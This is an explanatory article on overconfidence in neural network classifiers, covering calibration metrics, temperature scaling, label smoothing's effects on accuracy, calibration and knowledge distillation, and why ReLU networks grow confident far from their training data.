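# Training Classifiers and Language Models to Be Less Overconfident: Label Smoothing, Outlier Exposure and Their Trade-offs

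## What overconfidence is and how it is measured

A neural network classifier learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as scans into healthy and diseased. With each answer it gives a confidence score between 0 and 1, which users commonly read as the probability that the answer is right. The classifier is overconfident when its confidence is, on average, higher than the share of its answers that are right. If a diagnostic model reports 99% confidence in every finding but is wrong on one in ten, a hospital that uses the score to decide which scans a doctor should recheck will miss most of the errors.

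Overconfidence also occurs on inputs unlike the training data. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained to read handwritten digits, and it gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. Researchers have tried to fix both problems during training. Some methods change the loss function, the quantity that training minimises. The best-known of these is label smoothing, which softens the training targets. Other methods, such as outlier exposure, add examples on which the network should be unsure.

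### Why training inflates confidence

For each input, a classifier with K classes computes K raw scores, the logits z. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The model's answer is the class with the highest probability p, and its confidence is that probability. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the confidence is 0.67.

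Training compares these probabilities with a target, which is usually one-hot, meaning 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other. The standard loss is cross-entropy, −Σ qₖ log pₖ, where q is the target. With a one-hot target, this reduces to minus the log of the probability that the network gives to the labelled class. If the first class in the example is the right one, the loss is −ln 0.67, or about 0.41. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 doesn't change the answer, which was already right, but it raises that answer's probability to 0.87 and lowers the loss to 0.14. Tripling the original logits gives a probability of 0.95 and a loss of 0.05.

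The loss reaches zero only when the gap between the labelled class's logit and the others is infinite, so it keeps falling long after the network classifies the example correctly. The derivative of the loss with respect to the labelled class's logit is p − 1, where p is the predicted probability of that class. This is negative at any finite logits, so each training step on the example raises that logit. For every other class, the derivative is that class's own p, which is positive, so the step lowers its logit.

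*No Free Efficiency* (2026) cites a theoretical result of Soudry and colleagues that gradient-based training can keep enlarging a model's weights and the gaps between its logits after the training error reaches zero. The result applies to data that the model can separate without error and to models whose outputs scale with their weights in a regular way. The paper adds that rising confidence is not in itself miscalibration, since it would be justified if accuracy on new inputs rose in step. A network becomes overconfident when, for example, it is right on nearly all of its training examples and perhaps three quarters of new ones, but is as confident on the new ones as on the training examples.

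Cross-entropy does not inherently cause overconfidence, because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the stated probability equals the true one. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) point out in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that such losses guarantee perfect calibration at their minimum if the data are unlimited. The guarantee does not extend to a finite training set that a large network can fit almost perfectly.

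### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if, for every confidence level p, a fraction p of the answers it gives with that confidence are correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one groups predictions by similar confidence, takes the absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of the predictions.

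Suppose a classifier answers 100 questions. On 60 of them its mean confidence is 95% and it gets 51 right, which is 85%. On the other 40 its mean confidence is 60% and it gets 26 right, which is 65%. The ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 percentage points. Over all 100 questions, mean confidence is 81% and accuracy is 77%, a net overconfidence of 4 points. This is smaller than the ECE because the classifier is overconfident on the first group and underconfident on the second, so the two gaps partly cancel. They don't cancel in ECE, which averages absolute gaps, but for the same reason ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

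ECE is also hard to estimate. Minderer and colleagues explain that wide groups hide gaps between confidence and accuracy, which lowers the estimate, while groups with few predictions show gaps by chance, which raises it. The upward bias is larger for less accurate models. For one family of networks, changing only the number of groups changed whether ECE appeared to rise or fall with the error rate. Differences of a fraction of a point therefore deserve little weight, and figures from papers that group their predictions differently are not strictly comparable.

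### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Calibration is a different property from ranking, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A classifier that gives 90% on every input and is right 90% of the time has an ECE of zero, but a user who wants to send the doubtful cases to a human cannot use its confidence to find them, since it is the same for errors and successes. A second classifier, also right 90% of the time, might give 99% to each of its right answers and 98% to each of its wrong ones. It is overconfident by about 9 points, yet a threshold between the two values separates all its errors from its successes.

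Ranking matters most in selective classification, where the system answers only if its confidence is above a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and risk is the error rate among those. The classifier with the 100 questions has a risk of 23% at full coverage. If it answers only the 60 questions on which it is more confident, it makes 9 errors, so coverage is 60% and risk is 15%. Plotting risk against coverage for different thresholds gives a risk-coverage curve. This curve is flat for the classifier that always gives 90% confidence, because it can only drop inputs at random, which leaves the expected risk at 10%.

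*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes two ways of using the trade-off: fix the risk and maximise coverage, or fix the coverage and minimise risk. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) fixed the risk on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They could guarantee, with probability 99.9%, that the right class would be missing from the network's five best guesses in at most 2% of the cases it answered. To meet that guarantee, the network had to refuse to answer a little over 40% of the images.

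The AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn positive gets a higher score than a randomly drawn negative, with ties counting half. Say three right answers have confidences of 95%, 90% and 60%, and two wrong ones have 80% and 50%. The right answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and so does the classifier whose confidence is always 90%.

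Hendrycks and Gimpel used AUROC to show that a network's confidence can help separate right answers from wrong ones even when it is far too high. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their network's wrong answers had a mean confidence of 80%. Its right answers had higher confidence still, and the AUROC for telling the two apart was 93%. On the harder CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the AUROC was 87%.

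### Detecting novel inputs

Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested whether the same score could detect inputs from a different source, and it often could. For the CIFAR-10 network, confidence separated CIFAR-10 test images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95%. Detection worked much less well for a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on weblogs, whose style is fairly close to newswire. The tagger's mean confidence on weblogs was 93%, and the AUROC was only 61%.

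Papers on this problem often report FPR95, the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the positives. Its value depends on which inputs count as positive. If a detector is tested on 100 familiar and 100 novel inputs, with the familiar ones as positives, and the threshold that accepts 95 familiar inputs also accepts 30 novel ones, FPR95 is 30%. If the novel inputs are the positives instead, the threshold that flags 95 of them might also flag 55 familiar inputs, which gives the same detector an FPR95 of 55%. AUROC does not have this ambiguity, because swapping the positive and negative classes and reversing the sign of the score leaves it unchanged.

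An input can be novel in two ways. A new-class input belongs to none of the classes the network was trained on (semantic shift). A shifted input belongs to a known class but looks different (covariate shift), like a sketch of a dog shown to a network trained only on photographs of dogs. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent and gives examples from the road: a bicycle is a new-class input for a system with no bicycle category, and familiar objects at night are shifted inputs.

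A shifted input still has a correct answer among the known classes, so accuracy and calibration remain meaningful, and the ideal network would answer correctly or lower its confidence to match its lower accuracy. For a new-class input, every available answer is wrong, so *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) holds that a model should make no prediction. A training method that makes a network unsure of anything unusual might do very well on new classes but cause the network to reject dog sketches that it could have classified.

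Out-of-distribution detection means flagging inputs that do not come from the training distribution. In practice, the aim is usually to detect new classes. In the closely related field of open-set recognition, experimenters typically withhold some classes of a dataset during training and include them at test time. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that the two fields had developed separately, with very similar methods but different test protocols.

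### The 2017 finding

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) prompted much of the modern interest in overconfidence. Work from 2005 had found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-class problems. Guo and colleagues tested then-current image networks, including ResNets and DenseNets (deep designs with connections that skip layers), on six image datasets, and smaller networks on four text datasets. The networks' expected calibration error (ECE) was typically between 4 and 10%.

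The best-known comparison in "On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" is between LeNet, a five-layer network designed in the 1990s, and a 110-layer ResNet, both on CIFAR-100. The ResNet was more accurate, with a test error of 27.8% compared with LeNet's 44.9%, but it was less well calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5% compared with 4.9%.

Four factors were associated with the deterioration, though the researchers wrote that they could not "claim causality" for any of them. In a ResNet, ECE grew with the number of layers and their width. Adding batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the signals inside a network to ease training, worsened the calibration of a six-layer network but slightly improved its accuracy. The fourth factor was the trend towards less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. When the researchers increased this penalty, calibration kept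 improving well after accuracy had peaked.

One of their training curves does fit the mechanism described earlier. A 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 began to overfit its probabilities late in training. Its cross-entropy on test images rose while its test error continued to fall, from 29% to 27%.

### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues recommended correcting overconfidence with temperature scaling, which does not change training. It divides all the logits by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax. For example, logits of 6, 3 and 0 give a confidence of 95%. With T = 3, they become 2, 1 and 0, and the confidence falls to 67%. T is chosen after training by minimising cross-entropy on held-out labelled examples, which takes a fraction of a second.

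Temperature scaling cannot change accuracy, because it divides every logit by the same positive number, so the largest logit stays the largest. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that it is the only linear correction to the logits that never changes the predicted class. They trace the idea back to a statistical test that Cox proposed in 1958.

The table shows some of Guo and colleagues' results, with ECE computed over 15 groups. LeNet, ResNet and DAN are types of network, and the number after each name is its number of layers. Reuters and 20 News are collections of news texts.

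| Data | Network | Test error | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet 5 | 15.57% | 3.02% | 0.93% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet 110 | 6.21% | 4.60% | 0.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet 5 | 44.92% | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet 110 | 27.83% | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| ImageNet | ResNet 152 | 22.31% | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| 20 News | DAN 3 | 20.06% | 8.02% | 4.11% |
| Reuters | DAN 3 | 2.97% | 0.85% | 0.91% |

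Any training method meant to improve calibration should be compared with temperature scaling, which fits a single number after training. A new loss function that cut the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 5% would still do worse than temperature scaling alone. The fair test is whether a difference remains after applying temperature scaling to both the network trained with the new loss and the one trained without it.

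Adjusting the temperature does not correct wrong answers. With two classes, it leaves the ranking of inputs by confidence unchanged. With more, it can reorder some of them, though that is not why people use it. The chosen temperature also depends on the held-back examples. Mattei and Loureiro show that if the network makes no errors on them, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which amounts to complete certainty. A small calibration set on which the network happens to make no errors would therefore make overconfidence worse.

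### Newer networks

In 2021, Minderer and colleagues tested 180 image models from 16 families and found no general trend toward worse calibration as accuracy improved, contrary to what the 2017 result had suggested. The Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, two recent designs that don't use convolutions (the sliding filters of earlier image networks), were among the most accurate and best calibrated models, both before and after temperature scaling. Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on familiar images but usually better calibrated on corrupted images, which are shifted inputs.

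The amount of pretraining data (images used for a first round of training) did not explain the differences. For one ResNet, a roughly 300-fold increase left the ECE after temperature scaling practically unchanged at 1.85%. Minderer and colleagues suspected the architecture but did not isolate which part of it mattered. To test how much calibration matters in use, they simulated a system that could abstain for a fixed penalty. They compared a large model with a smaller one whose error rate was 8 points higher and whose ECE was 0.9 points lower. The larger model had a lower total penalty at any abstention rate up to 70%.

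In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three newer image models with three older ones and found the newer ones underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt, a modernised convolutional network, had 86.2% accuracy and an ECE of 9.4%, which temperature scaling cut to 1.6%. For the Vision Transformer, which had 81.8% accuracy, temperature scaling cut ECE from 3.8% to 2.1%. Six models are a small sample, and the study did not separate the effects of architecture, pretraining and regularisation.

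The newer networks' ECE fell as Hekler and colleagues corrupted the images more heavily, partly because shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which offsets a network's initial underconfidence. Minderer and colleagues had warned in 2021 against reading such a pattern as good calibration. This offset also explains how recalibration can backfire. On the two heaviest levels of corruption, a temperature fitted on clean images left EVA, one of the newer networks, with an ECE 1.8 and 3.4 points higher than without correction.

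Overconfidence has not gone away. When Hekler and colleagues adapted their networks to medical images, calibration error again rose along with classification error as they corrupted the images, for all the networks including ConvNeXt. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), a small text classifier was overconfident at every training set size, by 4.8 points with 5% of the data and by 6.6 points with all of it, although the training program re-fitted the classifier's temperatures each time, using 14 examples at the smallest size.

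## Label smoothing, 2015 to 2019: softer targets, accuracy and calibration

Label smoothing is meant to stop a network's confidence from rising too far during training by making the targets less extreme, whereas temperature scaling lowers confidence after training. Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues introduced label smoothing in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), as one of several changes to Google's Inception image network. They argued that a network trained on one-hot targets may overfit if it learns to give full probability to every training label. They also argued that the resulting large gaps between logits make it harder for the network to adapt, because the gradient on each logit is never larger than 1.

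### The smoothed target

Label smoothing mixes the one-hot target with the uniform distribution over the K classes, giving the one-hot target weight 1 − α and the uniform distribution weight α. The new target is:

- 1 − α + α/K for the labelled class
- α/K for every other class

With α = 0.1 and ten classes, the labelled class has a target of 0.91 and each of the others has a target of 0.01. Szegedy and colleagues used α = 0.1 on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, where the targets are 0.9001 and 0.0001. Some later papers divide α among only the other K − 1 classes, which makes almost no difference when K is large.

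The smoothed target is also the average result of replacing each training label, with probability α, with a class drawn at random from all K. With ten classes and α = 0.1, this redraws a tenth of the labels on average, and 9% end up wrong because a tenth of the redraws return the original class. Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so the loss on the smoothed target equals the average loss over these random replacements, without the noise of sampling them. *Regularization via Structural Label Smoothing* (2020) points out that a 2016 method did flip labels at random, and that its expected labels are exactly those of label smoothing.

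Szegedy and colleagues also split the loss into two parts. Writing H for cross-entropy, q for the one-hot target, q′ for the smoothed one, u for the uniform distribution and p for the network's prediction:

H(q′, p) = (1 − α) H(q, p) + α H(u, p)

The last term, H(u, p), equals KL(u‖p) + ln K. Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

KL(u‖p) = Σₖ (1/K) ln((1/K) / pₖ)

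The penalty is zero when the prediction is uniform and grows without limit as the probability of any class approaches zero. Since ln K is a constant, label smoothing amounts to ordinary cross-entropy plus this penalty for moving away from the uniform distribution. With α = 0.1, the penalty has one-ninth the weight of the cross-entropy. Szegedy and colleagues mentioned that one could penalise low entropy instead, but did not try it.

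### A finite best logit gap

In the earlier example with three classes and a one-hot target, scaling up the logits of 2, 1 and 0 kept lowering the loss. With label smoothing at α = 0.1, the loss is 0.51 for the original logits, 0.34 when they are doubled, 0.35 when tripled and 0.42 when quadrupled. It rises again because further scaling increases the loss terms for the two other classes by more than it reduces the term for the labelled class.

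Cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction equals the target. Under the softmax, the difference between two logits is the log of the ratio of their probabilities, so the best gap between the labelled class and any other is:

ln[(1 − α + α/K) / (α/K)] = ln(1 + K(1 − α)/α)

For α = 0.1, the smoothed loss is lowest when the labelled class's logit exceeds each of the others by ln 91, or about 4.5, with ten classes, and by ln 9,001, or about 9.1, with 1,000 classes. With ten classes, the derivative of the loss with respect to the labelled class's logit is that class's predicted probability minus 0.91, rather than minus 1 as it would be without smoothing. If the probability rises above 0.91, the derivative becomes positive and the next training step on that example lowers the logit.

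*Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) measured the gap between the largest logit and the average of the rest on ImageNet's validation images for two versions of a 50-layer ResNet, one trained with label smoothing and one without. With smoothing, the gaps centred on the theoretical value of 9.1 and had fewer extreme values than without it.

### Why a perfect fit is underconfident

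A label is not always certain given the input. For a blurred photograph that 80% of annotators would call a cat, the true probability of the label "cat" is 0.8. Let πₖ be the true probability of class k for a given input. Averaged over the labels that the input might receive, the one-hot target is π, so the average smoothed target is (1 − α)π + αu. Because cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, the expected loss is lowest when the prediction equals this average:

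pₖ = (1 − α)πₖ + α/K

*Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) gives this derivation and concludes that smoothing pushes a model to be less confident on all inputs. With ten classes and α = 0.1, a network that fits this solution perfectly gives the blurred cat a probability of 0.73 instead of 0.8, and gives a label that is certain 0.91 instead of 1. Its predictions are still as accurate as possible, because mixing in the uniform distribution does not change which class is most probable.

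Such a network is underconfident. If its answer has true probability c, its confidence is too low by α(c − 1/K). The average shortfall is α times the difference between accuracy and 1/K. A network with ten classes, 90% accuracy and α = 0.1 would have an ECE of 8 percentage points, while a perfectly fitted network trained on one-hot targets would have an ECE of zero. Label smoothing can therefore improve calibration only by offsetting overconfidence from other sources, chiefly overfitting.

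How much smoothing a network needs depends on how much it would otherwise overfit, which varies with the data and the architecture. The same value of α can leave one network overconfident and make another underconfident. Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2026), in *FedLAS*, object that the usual methods smooth by a fixed, uniform rule and only counter overconfidence, although a network may be overconfident on some training examples and underconfident on others.

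### Choosing α when labels are wrong

Chen, Ziyin and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of How Label Smoothing Affects Generalization*, derived the best target probability for the labelled class when overfitting comes from wrong labels. They assumed two classes and a network that reproduces its training targets exactly, giving probability t to each example's label. If the proportion of correct training labels is a, and all the test labels are correct, the test loss is −a ln t − (1 − a) ln(1 − t), which is lowest at t = a. If 10% of the training labels are wrong, the best target is therefore 0.9.

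The best target is lower if the test labels contain errors at the same rate as the training labels. The two sets then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², which is 0.82 for a = 0.9. Chen and colleagues consider this case more realistic for standard datasets, where the same procedure produces both sets of labels. With no wrong labels, their formula gives no smoothing, because label errors are the only cause of overfitting it includes.

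*To Smooth or Not?* (2021) gives nearly the opposite advice. On a synthetic two-class problem with 40% of labels flipped, the best smoothing rate was −0.4, meaning a target above 1 for the labelled class and below 0 for the other. The paper's explanation is that noisy labels already make a network less confident, so further smoothing is harmful. The results probably disagree because the networks learn differently from wrong labels. Smoothing helps a network that memorises each wrong label and becomes too confident in it, whereas a network that learns the average of the noisy labels already has low confidence.

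### Effects on accuracy

Szegedy and colleagues judged label smoothing by its effect on errors. On ImageNet, it lowered Inception's error rate from 23.1% to 22.8%, and the share of images whose correct class was not among the network's five best guesses fell from 6.3% to 6.1%. *Bag of Tricks* reported accuracy gains of 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points on ImageNet for three networks.

In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) found that label smoothing with α = 0.1 changed accuracy little or not at all. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy of a 56-layer ResNet rose from 72.1% to 72.7%. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of AlexNet, an older design, fell from 86.8% to 86.7%, which is within the variation between training runs. Inception-v4 stayed at 80.9% on ImageNet.

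The benefit also varies with the number of classes and how evenly the examples are spread across them. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*, trained two ResNets on subsets of ImageNet. Smoothing's average gain was 0.9 points with 100 classes, 0.5 with 500 and 0.2 with all 1,000. On long-tailed datasets, where a few classes have most of the examples, smoothing usually lowered accuracy. A 50-layer ResNet's accuracy fell from 41.0% to 40.0% on a long-tailed version of ImageNet. Shen and colleagues suspect that spreading α equally over common and rare classes favours the common ones.

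Results also vary in more recent comparisons. *Label Smoothing++* (Chhabra, Venkateswara and Li, 2025) reports gains of at most about 0.4 points for five networks on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The language model BERT gained between 0.07 and 0.13 points on three text datasets. A video network gained much more, rising from 45.9% to 49.7% on HMDB51, a set of clips of human actions.

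### Effects on calibration

Müller and colleagues compared label smoothing with temperature scaling on two image tasks and one translation task. For translation, they measured the calibration of the Transformer, a network that translates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They gave it the correct beginning of each German sentence and checked its confidence in the next token.

| Task | Network | ECE with one-hot targets | ECE with temperature scaling | ECE with label smoothing |
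|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-56 | 15.0% | 2.1% (T = 1.9) | 2.4% (α = 0.05) |
| ImageNet | Inception-v4 | 7.1% | 2.2% (T = 1.4) | 3.5% (α = 0.1) |
| English to German | Transformer | 5.6% | 1.8% (T = 1.13) | 1.9% (α = 0.1) |

Label smoothing removed most of the miscalibration on CIFAR-100, ImageNet and translation, but it never did better than temperature scaling, which needs no retraining. The difference between the two methods is too small to matter on CIFAR-100 and translation. It is larger on ImageNet, though Müller and colleagues had not tuned α extensively there. These results give no reason to prefer smoothing if the goal is calibrated confidence and some held-out labelled examples are available.

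The size of the improvement on CIFAR-100 shows that training on smoothed targets changed how the network responded to unfamiliar images, beyond the effect of blending its outputs with the uniform distribution. The network trained on one-hot targets had 72% accuracy and an ECE of 15%. Because it was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence was about 87%. Mixing 5% of the uniform distribution into its outputs would have lowered this by only about 4 points. The network trained with α = 0.05 had a mean confidence within 2.4 points of its accuracy, which was more than 10 points lower than the first network's mean confidence.

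### Better translations despite worse likelihood

"Attention Is All You Need" (2017) reported that label smoothing improved the Transformer's translations but made its probabilities worse. The model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, rose from 25.3 to 25.8. Its perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token, worsened from 4.67 to 4.92 (lower is better).

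Perplexity can rise because a model that fits the smoothed targets perfectly does not predict the true probabilities. With α = 0.1, it gives every token at least 0.9 times its true probability, so smoothing can multiply its perplexity by up to 1/0.9, an increase of 11%. The actual increase was 5%. Szegedy and colleagues had noted that lower confidence might be undesirable if the goal was to maximise the likelihood of the training labels.

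Better calibration explains only part of label smoothing's gain in BLEU, a measure of translation quality. Translation systems use beam search, which builds several candidate sentences in parallel and keeps the most probable ones, so better calibrated probabilities should help it choose. Müller and colleagues tested this by varying the temperature of a Transformer trained on one-hot targets. Raising the temperature reduced its ECE and slightly improved its BLEU score, but the score never reached that of the network trained with label smoothing, even though the one-hot network had the better likelihood at every temperature they tried.

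Any change of temperature made both calibration and BLEU worse for the smoothed Transformer. The smoothed network had an ECE of 1.9% and the unsmoothed one had 1.8% after scaling, so smoothing gave no calibration advantage once both networks used their best temperature.

### Tight, equally spaced clusters

Müller and colleagues also examined what smoothing does inside a network. The last layer computes the logit of class k from a vector x, the activations of the layer before it, and a vector of weights wₖ, which they call the template of the class. Ignoring a constant offset, the logit is the product x·wₖ. It is related to the distance between the two vectors:

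‖x − wₖ‖² = x·x − 2 x·wₖ + wₖ·wₖ

The term x·x is the same for every class, and wₖ·wₖ usually varies little between classes, so a high logit means x lies close to the template. A smoothed target gives all the wrong classes the same probability, so the network must give them equal logits to match it. This means it must place every example close to the template of its own class and equally far from the templates of all the other classes.

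To visualize this, Müller and colleagues picked three classes at a time and projected the activations onto the plane through their templates. With one-hot targets, the examples of each class formed a broad cluster. With label smoothing at α = 0.1, the clusters of training examples were much tighter and sat at the corners of an equilateral triangle. On CIFAR-100, the projected activations also covered a smaller range, because smoothing limits the differences between logits.

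In the CIFAR-100 picture, a cluster that was very tight for training images spread towards the centre for validation images, where the network is less sure of the class. The network can therefore still give a range of confidences on new images. The smaller scale also helps, because an image that lands between two clusters no longer has a large gap between its logits.

Müller and colleagues used two breeds of poodle and a fish, the tench, to show that the tight clusters lose information. With one-hot targets, examples ranged continuously between the tench cluster and the poodle clusters, so one could tell how much a particular poodle resembled a tench. Smoothing removed almost all of this information.

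They also used 600 training images from two classes to estimate how much information the difference between two logits contained about which image had produced it. This mutual information first rose during training and then fell, particularly with smoothing. Late in training it was only slightly above ln 2, the value it would have if the logits identified an image's class and nothing else about it.

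### Worse teachers

The lost information matters in knowledge distillation, in which a small network, the student, learns to match the output probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. For an image of a handwritten 2, the teacher might assign a small probability to 3 and a far smaller one to 7. These probabilities contain information about the image that the label lacks. Distillation often divides the logits by a temperature above 1, which makes the small probabilities large enough to influence the student.

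Müller and colleagues first noticed on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, that a teacher trained with label smoothing could be more accurate yet produce a worse student. A teacher trained on one-hot targets with dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) had a test error of 0.67%, and its student had one of 0.74%. With label smoothing instead of dropout, the teacher's error fell to 0.59%, but its student's rose to 0.91%. Because the comparison also removed dropout, it doesn't isolate the effect of label smoothing.

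A larger experiment on CIFAR-10 used a ResNet-56 teacher and an AlexNet student, and varied only the targets. Smoothing improved the teacher's accuracy up to α = 0.6. But the students of smoothed teachers were no more accurate, and sometimes less accurate, than an AlexNet trained with label smoothing and no teacher. The students of the teacher trained on one-hot targets were more accurate than that AlexNet at every temperature tested. Müller and colleagues concluded that a more accurate network is not necessarily a better teacher.

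### Later challenges to the distillation result

Shen and colleagues disputed this in 2021. They agreed that smoothing erases information about how examples resemble other classes, but argued that the lost information is mostly about classes that are easy to tell apart, such as poodles and fish. For similar classes, such as two breeds of poodle, smoothing moves the clusters further apart, which should help the student. In their experiments, using ResNet-50 teachers trained with smoothing raised students' accuracy on ImageNet by 0.4 points for an 18-layer student and 0.7 for a 50-layer one. On CUB, a set of photographs of 200 kinds of bird, the gains were 1.3 and 1.4 points. Smoothing also made the CUB teacher itself 1.6 points more accurate, which may explain much of the students' gain there.

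*Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues, 2022) proposed that the distillation temperature explained the disagreement. Shen and colleagues had used a temperature of 1. The table gives some of the paper's student accuracies at different temperatures, with ResNet-50 teachers trained either on one-hot targets or with label smoothing at α = 0.1. MobileNet-V2 is a compact network designed for phones.

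| Data and student | Teacher's targets | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | One-hot | 71.5% | 71.3% | 69.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | Smoothed | 71.6% | 68.4% | 66.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | One-hot | 76.5% | 76.2% | 75.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Smoothed | 77.0% | 76.1% | 75.8% |
| CUB, MobileNet-V2 | One-hot | 81.1% | 81.9% | 81.3% |
| CUB, MobileNet-V2 | Smoothed | 81.7% | 80.6% | 79.0% |

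At a temperature of 1, the smoothed teacher produced the better student in all three cases. Higher temperatures always hurt its students, though its ResNet-50 student was still slightly ahead at T = 3. Chandrasegaran and colleagues argue that this happens because a higher temperature raises the teacher's probability for the most similar wrong class, while the probabilities of unrelated classes stay negligible. The student then learns to place standard poodles closer to miniature poodles, which undoes the separation that smoothing had created. They recommend distilling from smoothed teachers at T = 1.

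This explains the MNIST result, where the student learned by matching the teacher's logits directly with a squared loss, which Müller and colleagues noted is equivalent to using a high temperature. The same explanation does not apply to their CIFAR-10 result, because they used a temperature of 1 for all the smoothed teachers. They varied the temperature only for the teacher trained on one-hot targets, and they tried smoothing rates as high as 0.75. When each teacher in the table uses its best temperature, the one trained on one-hot targets does better by 0.2 points for MobileNet-V2 but worse for the two ResNets.

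In 2025, Chhabra and colleagues compared teachers trained with and without label smoothing on seven teacher-student pairs. The smoothed teacher produced the better student in six, by between 0.02 and 1.1 points. In the seventh, where a ResNet-50 taught the compact network ShuffleNet on CIFAR-100, the smoothed teacher's student was 0.8 points worse. The effect of smoothing a teacher depends on the temperature and the pair of networks, but smoothing does not generally ruin distillation, which the 2019 paper had suggested it might.

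### Use in current training

Chhabra and colleagues call label smoothing one of the standard ways of training neural networks. Xia and colleagues report that it is so common on ImageNet that researchers often use it by default without mentioning it in their papers. They also found that many pretrained models in torchvision and timm, two widely used software libraries whose training recipes aim for the highest accuracy, were trained with it. Xia and colleagues showed that label smoothing tends to make a model's confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, so someone who downloads one of these models may get this problem without having chosen label smoothing.

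The smoothing rate has changed little since 2015. *probly* (2026), a software library for measuring uncertainty, includes label smoothing among its calibration methods and uses a fixed rate of 0.1 in its benchmark. Researchers have also applied label smoothing to large language models, as in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025).

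## Training on unknown inputs, 2017 to 2018: generated samples and background classes

Label smoothing gives the gap between logits a finite best value, but only for inputs in the training set, because the loss doesn't depend on the network's outputs for any other inputs. A digit classifier trained on smoothed targets could still be 99% confident about a photograph of a shoe. In 2017 and 2018, several groups therefore added inputs from outside the known classes to the training data, and trained the network either to be unsure about them or to put them in a separate class.

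### Why confidence rises far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that overconfidence far from the training data is inherent in ReLU networks, a common type whose activation function replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. The proof also covers networks with convolutional layers, connections that skip layers, and max or average pooling.

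A ReLU network is piecewise linear. It divides the space of inputs into a finite number of convex regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Take an input x and follow the ray tx as t grows. A straight line that leaves a convex region cannot re-enter it, so the ray crosses only finitely many boundaries and then stays in one region for good. In that region, the logit of class k is:

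zₖ(tx) = t(vₖ·x) + aₖ

Here vₖ and aₖ are fixed for the region. The class with the largest slope vₖ·x leads every other class by a gap that grows in proportion to t, so its probability tends to 1. The argument fails only if two classes tie for the largest slope. If no two classes have the same vector v in the region, ties occur only in a negligible set of directions, so the theorem holds for almost any x.

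Suppose two classes have logits 2t and t far from the data. The gap is t, so the confidence in the first class is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which is 73% at t = 1, 99.3% at t = 5 and 99.995% at t = 10. Adding a constant to the second logit only delays the rise. With logits of 2t and t + 5, the second class has the higher logit until t = 5, but the confidence in the first reaches 99.3% by t = 10. Temperature scaling also only delays the rise, since dividing the original logits by 2 moves the point of 99.3% confidence from t = 5 to t = 10.

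*On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) proves that for ReLU networks, more elaborate uncertainty measures such as the variance between several networks' predictions also converge to fixed values far from the data, so they stop changing with distance.

Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, in which each logit is a sum of bumps centred on the training examples. Far from all the examples, every bump is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and the softmax probabilities are nearly uniform. The softmax function therefore does not by itself cause overconfidence far from the training data.

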